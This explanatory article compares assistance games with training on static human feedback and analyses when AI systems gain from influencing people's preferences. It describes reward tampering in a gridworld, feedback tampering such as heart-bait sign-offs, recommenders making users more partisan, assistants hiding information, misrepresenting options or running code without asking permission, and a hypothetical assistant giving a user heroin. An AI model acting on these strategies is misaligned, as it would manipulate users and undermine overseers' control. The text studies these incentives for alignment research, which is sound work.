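# Incentives to influence human preferences: online preference inference compared with training on static feedback

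## Two ways of learning what people want

Preference learning is a family of artificial intelligence methods that use people's choices, corrections and ratings to infer what they want. Recommender systems and chatbots such as ChatGPT use it. Some systems keep estimating a person's preferences while acting for that person, so every correction can change the next action. Others learn from a fixed set of judgements that developers collected before training. This difference is relevant to the worry that a system that scores well by satisfying people's preferences may score even better by changing them.

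### Why designers learn rewards instead of writing them

A reward function assigns a number to what a system does in a given situation, with higher numbers for better actions. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, collects the rewards and adjusts the policy to increase the total. The designer specifies a goal and leaves the optimiser to find the behaviour. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that this is appealing because it is too hard to write by hand a policy that steers a robot reliably through a cluttered room.

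However, goals that people write down tend to leave things out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Similarly, designers of commercial recommender systems rewarded engagement, and the systems promoted polarising, addictive or extremist content. Hadfield-Menell considers this successful optimisation of the wrong objective, and he expects such errors to do more harm as systems become more capable. Developers will use stronger systems where more is at stake, and those systems will be better at exploiting the gap between the written goal and the intended one.

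The alternative is to leave part of the reward function, the preference parameter θ, unspecified and infer it from people's behaviour. This parameter describes how a person evaluates outcomes, and the system does not observe it directly. A system can keep updating an estimate of θ, or its developers can train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how the people who gave the feedback would score a behaviour.

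### Inferring preferences while acting

Online preference inference means estimating a person's preferences while acting for that person, with each new response changing what the system does next. Its standard model is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and an assistant act in the same world. The human knows θ. The assistant knows only how probable each value of θ was at the start. Both observe the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. In symbols the game is

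M = ⟨S, Aᴴ, Aᴬ, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩

where

- S is the set of states the world can be in;
- Aᴴ and Aᴬ are the actions open to the human and to the assistant;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ) is the probability that state s′ follows when the two act in state s;
- Θ is the set of values that θ can take;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) is the shared reward;
- P₀(s, θ) is the probability of each starting state and each θ;
- γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

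The assistant "receives" the shared reward only in the sense that the reward measures how well the assistant and the human do together. The assistant's policy takes the history of states and actions as input, and that history does not include rewards. To increase the shared reward, the assistant has to infer θ from the human's actions.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observations of an expert working alone, while in the cooperative version the human and the robot work together. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses cooking as its example. The robot can start helping with the meal before it knows the recipe, and the human has a reason to cook in a way that reveals it.

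In a smaller example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items in any mix, and then the assistant makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose she makes two staples and, under the assistant's model of her, she does this only when θ is below 1/3. If all values of θ were equally likely at first, their average is now 1/6. On that estimate, 90 staples are worth 75 and the even mix is worth 50, so the assistant makes staples.

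Her best move changes once she takes the assistant into account. At θ = 0.49, working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 against 1.00 for one of each. But two staples would lead the assistant to make ninety more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each leads it to make fifty of both, worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.1 from the assistant's. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) makes the general point that the human has an incentive to behave informatively. The learning stops after a single move in this example, but in the full game it continues for as long as the two act together.

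For years researchers could solve only toy versions of the game. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in an environment modelled on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The assistant has to infer which house the player wants, from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, while it places and breaks blocks beside her. In one case the assistant built the walls too tall; the player broke one surplus block and the assistant removed the others. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158 and built roughly 27% of the house itself. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. The assistant can adapt to a new house without retraining because its policy takes the whole history as input, so a new move by the player changes its estimate of what she wants and therefore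 its next action.

The 2016 definition makes θ static, and Laidlaw and colleagues likewise draw one goal per episode. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is set before play begins. In each round, the human sees the current θ, and the assistant sees her action and then the reward for what the two of them did. The paper excludes preferences that depend on earlier rounds, and proves that allowing them would place fundamental limits on learning. This rules out any influence of the assistant on the person's preferences. The proof that an ideal assistant has no reason to influence anyone also assumes fixed preferences.

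### Training on a fixed set of judgements

Chatbot developers have mostly trained on static feedback instead. They fit a reward model to a fixed set of human judgements, then train a policy against it without collecting new judgements. The usual procedure for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

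They started from a language model already trained on example answers by human writers. To collect comparisons, they sampled between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked a labeller to rank them. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team hired about 40 contractors, and the reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

The reward model comes next. Its developers need a rule that connects scores, which nobody observes, with choices, which the labellers did make. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, is the popular one. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

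P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes the same rule as σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all the comparisons, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one.

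The rule assumes that one hidden reward function explains every choice. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the single score is at best a compromise among the labellers' preferences.

Finally the developers freeze the reward model and optimise the policy against it. The policy gets a prompt, produces one response, receives a score, and the episode ends. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the objective that this step pursues; in slightly simpler notation, it is to maximise

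average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term measures how far the responses of the policy π have drifted from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. In the InstructGPT work, this step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy cannot change the labellers' earlier feedback during this step.

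Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It adjusts the policy directly so that preferred responses become more likely, relative to π₀, than rejected ones. It still learns from a fixed set of comparisons and, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, has the same optimal policy.

The two methods also differ in whose preferences they learn. In an assistance game, the assistant serves the person whose actions it observes. The InstructGPT reward model reflects the preferences of a group of contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and most people who later use InstructGPT are in neither group.

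### Systems between the two

Few deployed systems rely purely on online inference or purely on static feedback. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons on the newest policy, fitting a new reward model and training again. Most of their comparisons came from the early, supervised models, but some came from policies that had been through reinforcement learning. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT‑4o in a year, each with new training after the initial pretraining, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

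Training in repeated rounds can still rely on static feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model in rounds on about 89,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. It uses conversations because, by the paper's account, only 1–3% of users click a feedback button, whereas 12% of the conversations show signs of dissatisfaction and 5% show signs of satisfaction. Each round pairs the reply that annoyed the user, as the rejected response, with a new response from the current model. The model and its new responses change from round to round, but the human feedback stays the same because all the users finished talking before training began.

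Other developers collected feedback from the people using the product instead of paid labellers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe such a system at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a response, and about 0.1% of responses get one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained policies against it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, the policy trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. As with InstructGPT, the reward model stays frozen during policy training. But the data comes from the same population that the new policy will talk to, so users' reactions to that policy can feed the next reward model if developers retrain on them.

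OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as another reward signal. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Assistants that learn one user's tastes across sessions come closer to online inference. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's internal activations on its first reply with those on the reply it gives after the user has asked for a change, such as a shorter answer or a missing derivation. It averages this difference over the user's past sessions and adds the result to the activations when the user asks something new, which steers the answer without changing the model's weights. In a test with 40 simulated users and another language model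 as judge, the steered answers beat the unsteered ones on new topics, though real users may be less consistent than simulated ones. The method estimates something like θ for one person, but it doesn't reward the model for what the user will want next week. How often a system updates its estimate of a user's preferences is a separate design choice from how far ahead it plans, so a system can update often without planning ahead at all.

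### Three ways to gain from influence

Laidlaw and colleagues consider assistance games safer than RLHF. They argue that an RLHF policy gains whenever it fools a labeller into giving a good rating, whereas an assistant in an assistance game gains only if the person's true reward increases. This argument is about feedback and assumes that the person's true reward function is fixed. If that function can change, the question of whether a system has an incentive to influence people takes three forms.

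The assistant would gain from changing a person's preferences if it could. If the person in the earlier example values paperclips and staples equally, the best the assistant can do for her is worth 50. If it could get her to care only about paperclips, 90 paperclips would be worth 90 by her new preferences. This can't happen in the game, because θ is defined as static, but people's preferences do change.

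A model may gain by tampering with feedback, that is, by changing the feedback people give, whether or not their preferences change. Han and colleagues report a mild case. When training optimized too strongly for predicted heart reactions, the model began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Such a line may earn a heart from a user without changing what she wants.

The assistant might also gain by making preferences simpler. In the Minecraft game, it can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house, but to place the final decorations it has to know exactly what the player has in mind, and every wrong block reduces its reward. A player who had come to want only plain, box-shaped houses would be much easier to help.

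## What counts as an incentive to influence preferences

In an assistance game, the reward depends directly on what the person wants. In most real systems, the link is indirect. The person gives feedback, the system or its developers estimate her preferences from it, and a program computes a reward from the estimate. A system can raise that reward by influencing her preferences, her feedback, the estimate, or the program.

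### Four possible targets

The system may change the preferences themselves. A news recommender, for example, can show a user political posts that make her more partisan, then earn more clicks with posts that match her new views. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. They use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, also let θ cover anything that affects how a person evaluates an outcome, including her beliefs and emotions. So a system that changes someone's beliefs may count as changing her preferences.

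A system may change people's feedback without changing their preferences. For example, labellers want correct answers, but an authoritative tone may fool them into approving wrong ones. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers this as a possible explanation for why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong.

An agent may keep its estimate of the user's preferences wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid in which an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent crosses the user's square, she corrects the mistake. An agent that walks around her keeps collecting rocks, without changing her preferences or the correction she would have given.

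An agent may also change the code or parameters that compute its reward. The same grid has two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The best plan for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is to set both rewards to +1 and collect all the rocks and diamonds.

A change in someone's preferences usually changes her honest feedback too, along with any accurate estimate of those preferences. But changing the feedback, the estimate or the code can leave her preferences unchanged. Securing the code against tampering therefore doesn't stop a recommender from making its users more partisan.

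### Ability, incentive, behaviour and intention

An AI system can be able to influence someone without gaining from it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge energises her, and she then values further nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the trainer stops nudging, she becomes tired again.

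Suppose each step is scored by the preferences Diana has at that step. Over one step, the trainer earns −100 by nudging her and 10 by doing nothing. Over two steps, it earns 0 by nudging both times and 20 by doing nothing. Over three steps, it earns 100 by nudging every time and 30 by doing nothing. The trainer can change Diana's preferences in all three cases, but it gains from doing so only if it plans over at least three steps.

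A system may also fail to learn behaviour that would increase its reward. In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues list several reasons: too little data, too little training, too little capacity, or a training process that settles on a good but suboptimal policy. The behaviour can also appear without the incentive. Even an untrained system with random parameters could behave manipulatively by chance, though this is extremely unlikely. Language models can pick up manipulative phrasing from novels and websites because imitating text lowers their training loss, even if the training doesn't reward any effect on the reader.

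Intention requires more than a regular pattern of behaviour. Carroll and colleagues attribute an intention to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers. They also describe a stricter test by Ashton, modelled on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had other options, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. These conditions are hard to check in a language model, which has no separate, readable model of the world. Another approach is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it finds a new way to keep its influence, which would look like planning.

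Lawyers can establish an AI system's intention without looking inside it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes imputing that intention from the system's designers, the product, the user or the foreseeable effects. On that view, a chatbot could have a legally relevant intention even if it does no planning.

### Finding incentives on a diagram

Researchers need a way to identify incentives before a system has learned anything. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect nodes without forming loops. Decision nodes are the system's choices, utility nodes are the quantities it maximises, and structural nodes are the other variables, such as a user's opinion. An arrow into a structural or utility node means that one variable can affect another. An arrow into a decision node represents information the system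 has when it decides.

In their main example, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinion, and the posts and the opinion both affect her clicks:

posts → opinion → clicks

posts → clicks

An instrumental control incentive exists only for variables that the system can affect and whose control matters for its utility. The recommender would also benefit from setting the opinions that users had before they arrived, but its decision can't affect those, so it has no such incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) criticised an earlier set of criteria for overstating the incentives that shape a system's policy, in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*.

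The formal test for a variable X imagines a mixed situation. The system makes its best decision, but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. Call the utility in this situation U_{X_d}. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where E is the expected value and o is what the system observes before deciding. In other words, the effect of the decision on utility through X makes a difference.

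Some invented numbers help here. Suppose apolitical posts leave a user's opinion alone, political posts make her more partisan, and her click rates are as follows:

| | Original opinion | More partisan opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 50% | 30% |
| Political posts | 40% | 80% |

Political posts are the best choice because they make the user more partisan, and she then clicks 80% of the time. If she saw the same posts but kept her original opinion, she would click only 40% of the time. Because the change in opinion doubles the click rate, there is an instrumental control incentive on her opinion.

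Now suppose she clicks on 80% of political posts whatever her opinion. The recommender still chooses political posts and her opinion still changes, but the change no longer leads to more clicks, so the recommender has no incentive to cause it. The diagram still has a path from posts through opinion to clicks, because her opinion affects how she responds to apolitical posts.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot change X or changing X cannot affect utility. "Allows" means that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would create the incentive, though others may not. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues conclude that a diagram can rule out such an incentive but never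 establish it. For instance, if a reward function already gives every situation the maximum reward, tampering with it gains nothing, even though the path exists.

The method also does not measure how strong an incentive is. It requires someone to choose the diagram's nodes and know which arrows belong between them. A diagram may have separate nodes for a person's beliefs and preferences, while the system's internal model of her does not separate the two. Carroll and colleagues warn that the system's planning might then not look like planning to influence anyone, even if it has that result.

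### Comparing influence with inaction

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how someone's preferences develop with and without the system. They use a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the person's reward function can change and the system's actions can change it. The comparison is with an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. They give three definitions:

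- The **natural reward evolution** is the probability distribution P(ξ^θ | π_noop), where ξ^θ = (θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}) is the sequence of the person's reward functions over H steps.
- A policy π **influences** the person's reward function if P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).
- An objective creates an **influence incentive** if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person's reward function.

People's preferences also change without an AI system, so influence is measured against how they would have changed anyway. Keeping someone's preferences the same therefore counts as influence if they would otherwise have changed. An incentive to influence preferences exists only if every optimal policy influences them. If one optimal policy does not, there is no incentive, even though training might produce another that does.

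Any difference in the probabilities is enough to meet the definitions, regardless of how large the change is or whether it is welcome. Carroll and colleagues also roughly define the direction of influence: an incentive pushes towards a particular reward function if that function is the most likely one at the end under any optimal policy but not under inaction.

Their definition of an incentive is broader than the one based on diagrams because it includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. Its best policy is to choose actions at random. If these actions happen to change a person's preferences, the system gains nothing from the change, so there is no instrumental control incentive. But every optimal policy causes the change, so there is an influence incentive. The political posts that get 80% of clicks whatever the user's opinion are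 a similar case if "doing nothing" means showing apolitical posts.

Calling this an incentive stretches the ordinary meaning, since the objective doesn't reward the change. Carroll and colleagues accept the broader usage because they doubt that accidental influence is generally harmless. Some proposed remedies prevent a system from taking its effects on people into account during training and assume the remaining side effects will be mild. Carroll and colleagues point to a simulated recommender in which this assumption failed.

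In one respect, however, the diagram-based definition includes more, so neither definition can replace the other. If partisan users in the table clicked on only 45% of political posts, apolitical posts would get the most clicks, at 50%, and would leave the user's opinion unchanged. There would be no influence incentive if inaction meant showing apolitical posts. But there would still be an instrumental control incentive, because the recommender gains by leaving the opinion as it is. A more partisan opinion would reduce clicks on apolitical posts to 30%.

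### A tutor, a therapist and clickbait

A tutoring system can have an incentive to influence its students because influencing them is its purpose. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a reinforcement learning system that chooses the order of maths exercises. A student might start using it to pass an exam and come to enjoy maths. If the objective measures long-term learning and interested students learn more, the best policy may be to awaken that interest, and the system then has both an influence incentive and an instrumental control incentive. If the objective measures only the next quiz, and the best exercises for it happen to awaken the same interest, the system has only the influence incentive, though the student may be equally happy in either case.

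Therapy shows why a person's starting preferences are a poor baseline for judging influence. Suppose a client believes that an unhealthy way of thinking is good for him, but would have begun to question it on his own. A chatbot that keeps encouraging that thinking influences him, even though his view is the same at the end as at the start. A therapist who helps him question it earlier also influences him, because the definition compares the whole sequence of his preferences and covers both helpful and harmful influence.

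When a recommender shows clickbait, its influence on the user may be a by-product. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets more engagement than news at first but makes users lose trust in the recommendations, which lowers engagement later. A recommender that maximizes only the next reward shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it. Her later disillusionment does not affect that reward, so a diagram whose only utility node is the next reward has no path from the disillusionment to utility. A recommender that plans further ahead takes the later loss of engagement into account, which favors showing news instead.

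This case also depends on what counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues treat news as the default because they expect a recommender based on upvotes to show it, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If users would otherwise have been on a competitor's site full of clickbait, the same recommendations might not count as influence. Whether inaction is a good standard for what a system should do is a separate question.

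### What manipulation adds

Influence, as defined here, can be good or bad, but calling it "manipulation" is usually a criticism. Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Researchers disagree about which of these a definition should require.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call an attempt she is aware of persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) argue against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, because a person can recognise a guilt trip and still be manipulated by it.

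*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. But users may know what a recommender is for and still not understand how it was trained or how it chooses posts, and it is hard to say in general which of these gaps in understanding matter. Manipulation can also rely on true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes that really happened.

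Harm is just as difficult to specify. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to opt out. The result may be good, but the method arguably still harms people by bypassing their deliberation. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. The maths tutor would then be manipulative even if the student had asked it to make her more interested in maths.

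A closer look at the reward functions can't settle these disputes. Carroll and colleagues give a second example, in which Bob strongly dislikes conspiracy theories, but if an AI system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more. The available actions, their effects and the rewards are mathematically identical to those in the trainer example, so both definitions of an incentive give the same answer for Bob as for Diana. Many people would object to what happens to Bob but welcome the trainer's nudges, especially if Diana had asked for them when she signed up.

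## An ideal assistant with fixed preferences

Diana's trainer gained by changing her preferences because its reward followed them. In an assistance game, the assistant only has to find out what the person's preferences are. An assistant that plays this game perfectly has no reason to shift the person's preferences, or even its own estimate of them. The argument rests on four premises:

1. θ is fixed before the assistant acts, so nothing the assistant does can change it.
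2. The reward depends on the true θ, not on the assistant's estimate of θ or on what the person says about it.
3. The assistant's model of how θ produces behaviour is correct.
4. There is one principal, that is, one person for whom the assistant acts.

The game's definition supplies every premise except the correct model of the person. To learn from an action, the assistant has to know how likely that action was under each possible θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that this likelihood depends on the person's entire policy, not just the action she took. For example, her choice of a short news digest over a long analysis is strong evidence of her tastes if people who like analyses never pick digests, but it is no evidence if she chose on a busy morning, when everyone picks digests.

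### Why the estimate cannot drift in a convenient direction

Before acting, the assistant gives each θ a probability b(θ), its prior. It then follows a policy π and observes some evidence o, such as the person's answer to a question. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of θ given that evidence:

b(θ | o, π) = P(o | θ, π) · b(θ) / P(o | π)

The assistant doesn't know in advance what the answer will be, but it can work out what its posterior will be on average:

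Σₒ P(o | π) · b(θ | o, π) = Σₒ P(o | θ, π) · b(θ) = b(θ)

The last step holds because, for any given θ, the probabilities of all the possible answers add up to 1. This removes the policy from the expression, so the expected posterior equals the prior whatever the assistant does. A particular answer can make a convenient θ more likely only if some other answer would have made it less likely, and these changes cancel when weighted by the probability of each answer.

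Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in a reply to Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). He called a learning process unbiased if, under every sequence of actions, its estimates form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. He wrote that a process is unbiased if the person's values are not a causal result of what the assistant does. A fixed θ meets this condition. If the assistant could change θ, the prior would depend on π.

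Distorting the evidence also can't help the assistant in any other way, as long as the true θ determines the reward. Suppose the assistant can either observe the person's honest answer o or replace it with a distorted version o′, for instance by pressuring her. If it had the honest answer, it could always scramble it in the same way and act on the result. It can therefore do at least as well with o as with o′, and usually better, because distortion only loses information.

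### Digests or long analyses

An assistant supplies news to a reader who prefers either digests or long analyses, each with probability 0.5. A digest yields a reward of 10 if she prefers digests and 0 otherwise. An analysis yields 4 if she prefers analyses and 0 otherwise. The assistant can ask her which she prefers, or press her until she says "digests" regardless of her preference. Either action reduces the reward by 1.

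| What the assistant does | She prefers digests | She prefers analyses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serves digests | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Asks, then serves what she wants | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Presses her to say "digests", then serves them | 9 | −1 | 4 |

Asking is best. An honest answer moves the assistant's estimate that she prefers digests from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, with equal probability, so the average stays at 0.5. After the pressure, she always answers "digests", so the assistant loses 1 and its estimate doesn't change.

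Milder pressure does less damage but still doesn't help. If it works on only half of the readers who prefer analyses, the assistant hears "digests" 75% of the time and should put the probability that the reader prefers them at 2/3. It hears "analyses" the other 25% of the time and can be certain that she prefers them. The average probability that she prefers digests is again 0.5, and the assistant earns 5, less than it would by asking without pressure.

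Pressing the reader looks attractive only if a premise is false. If the reward depends on her answer instead of her true preference, saying "digests" counts as wanting them, and pressing yields 10 − 1 = 9. Pressing would also yield 9 if it changed her preference to digests, but a fixed θ rules that out.

Asking is worthwhile because the assistant is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell shows more generally that uncertainty about what a person values gives a system an incentive to seek her supervision. In the example, this incentive disappears well before the assistant is certain. Asking stops being worthwhile once the assistant puts the chance that she prefers digests above 75% or below 10%.

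### Influence that remains

The argument covers only preferences and estimates of them, so the assistant may still change what the person does or sees. Because her behaviour is useful evidence of her preferences, the assistant may ask her a question, and even that prompts her to do something she would not otherwise have done.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, asked whether an assistant that shares the person's goals would ever hide information from her. Earlier analyses let both players see the whole state of the world, but in this one each sees only part of it. An action interferes with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give her a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could generate the second from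 the first without knowing the state, for example by deleting part of the first.

An assistant may hide things to pass on what it knows. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. Only some work with her other software, and the assistant can see which. It can't talk to her, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions so that she can pick any that are left.

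If the programmer knows that the assistant follows this policy, the shorter list tells her more than the full one would. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference of this kind. Even individual acts of hiding are unnecessary if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, or can send her unlimited messages. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to hide information to matter even for assistants that can write to their users.

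The assistant may also misrepresent a user's options to find out what she wants. Suppose she has to choose between two CPU machines on a computing cluster, one with an AMD processor and the other with an Intel processor. She hardly cares which she gets, but she does care whether a machine is optimised for CPUs or GPUs, and the assistant will have to make that choice for her later. If she picks the machine she likes best, the assistant does best by making one of the two look like a GPU machine, because her pick then reveals whether she prefers CPUs or GPUs.

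The assistant could instead ask her what she prefers, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind one that makes so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden. They prove that the incentive goes away if she can communicate her preferences freely. It also goes away if she plays optimally, but this could mean choosing the AMD machine as a code for "I prefer graphics processors", which they consider implausible.

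Human error creates a further incentive to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often but not always, and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. For example, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so the user values that setting at the average, 4.

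With the model's rationality parameter β set to 1, a reader of the summary chooses correctly about 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. A reader of the manual almost always chooses correctly when the options differ in value by 7, but only 73% of the time when they differ by 1, and she earns 3.86 on average. The assistant therefore does slightly better by showing the summary, even though neither it nor the reader has private information and its model of her errors is exactly right.

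Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopping game with five products to see how these pressures trade off. A product's value is the sum of two attributes. The human sees one attribute of every product unless the assistant hides it, and the assistant sees the other attribute of some products. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding the attribute she would have seen for four of the five products, in effect choosing for her. A more rational human made better use of her own information, so hiding it did more harm. The assistant gained nothing by hiding attributes when it had no private information, and more private information justified more hiding. These results come from one small game and one model of human error, with no human participants.

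Emmons and colleagues call all this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. But the altered choice between machines would deceive a user who took the display at face value, as most users of real products probably would.

An assistant that shares the human's goals can also have reason to be open. In another example, the assistant tries to install CUDA, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine where logging is off. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the human does best not to run it, which is worth 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its errors. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work showing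 that RLHF can create an incentive to hide error messages to get better feedback.

An assistant may also skip the question when the person has something useful to say. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider code that deletes files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. They pay as follows if the code runs, and 0 if it doesn't:

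| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user can't tell which code it has. She does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The optimal assistant therefore sometimes denies the user the chance to stop it, even though she is fully rational and both want the same outcome.

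### When the assistant's model of the person is wrong

The premise that the assistant understands how preferences produce behaviour is the hardest to satisfy. Armstrong objected that CIRL specifies little about the human except that she knows the reward function. He argued that if the assistant models her as perfectly rational, and can also predict and manipulate her, it can force her to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise.

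Christiano replied that a wrong model does not create this incentive. If an assistant believes that anyone who says she likes death really does, it must also believe that it can't make her say so unless it is true, so it sees no reason to try. If it recognised its effect on what she says, it would stop treating her words as proof of what she likes.

Another commenter, jessicata, illustrated this with numbers. An assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, which is worth 5 to her if she does and −5 if she doesn't. It expects her to report her preference correctly 80% of the time, with or without the drug. Giving her heroin therefore has an expected value of −1 and provides no extra information, so the assistant doesn't do it. In reality, she might say she likes heroin after taking it, but the assistant does not foresee that.

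The outcome changes if the assistant uses one model to predict her words and another to interpret them. Suppose the first correctly predicts that she will say she likes heroin after taking it, while the second still treats that statement as 80% reliable. Her statement would raise the probability that she likes heroin from 40% to about 73%, and the estimated value of giving it to her from −1 to about 2.3. The assistant predicts this increase, so it gives her the drug. The expected posterior no longer equals the prior because the assistant averages over her possible statements using probabilities from a different model than the one that interprets them. As far as jessicata knew, nobody had advocated such a design, and Christiano saw no reason to build one.

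Armstrong answered that he did not need two contradictory models, because an assistant can predict behaviour correctly and still misread it. If you threaten someone with a gun and ask her to report that she is perfectly happy, an assistant with a sensible model of people will conclude that she is lying, but one that assumes people are always rational will conclude that she likes being threatened. The second assistant could threaten her without changing its estimate, because it already expected the threat to please her.

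Christiano's argument shows that an assistant with a single model has no reason, according to that model, to bias what it learns. But the expected posterior is only guaranteed to equal the prior under the assistant's own model. If that model is wrong, the assistant can manipulate someone even without an incentive to change its estimate.

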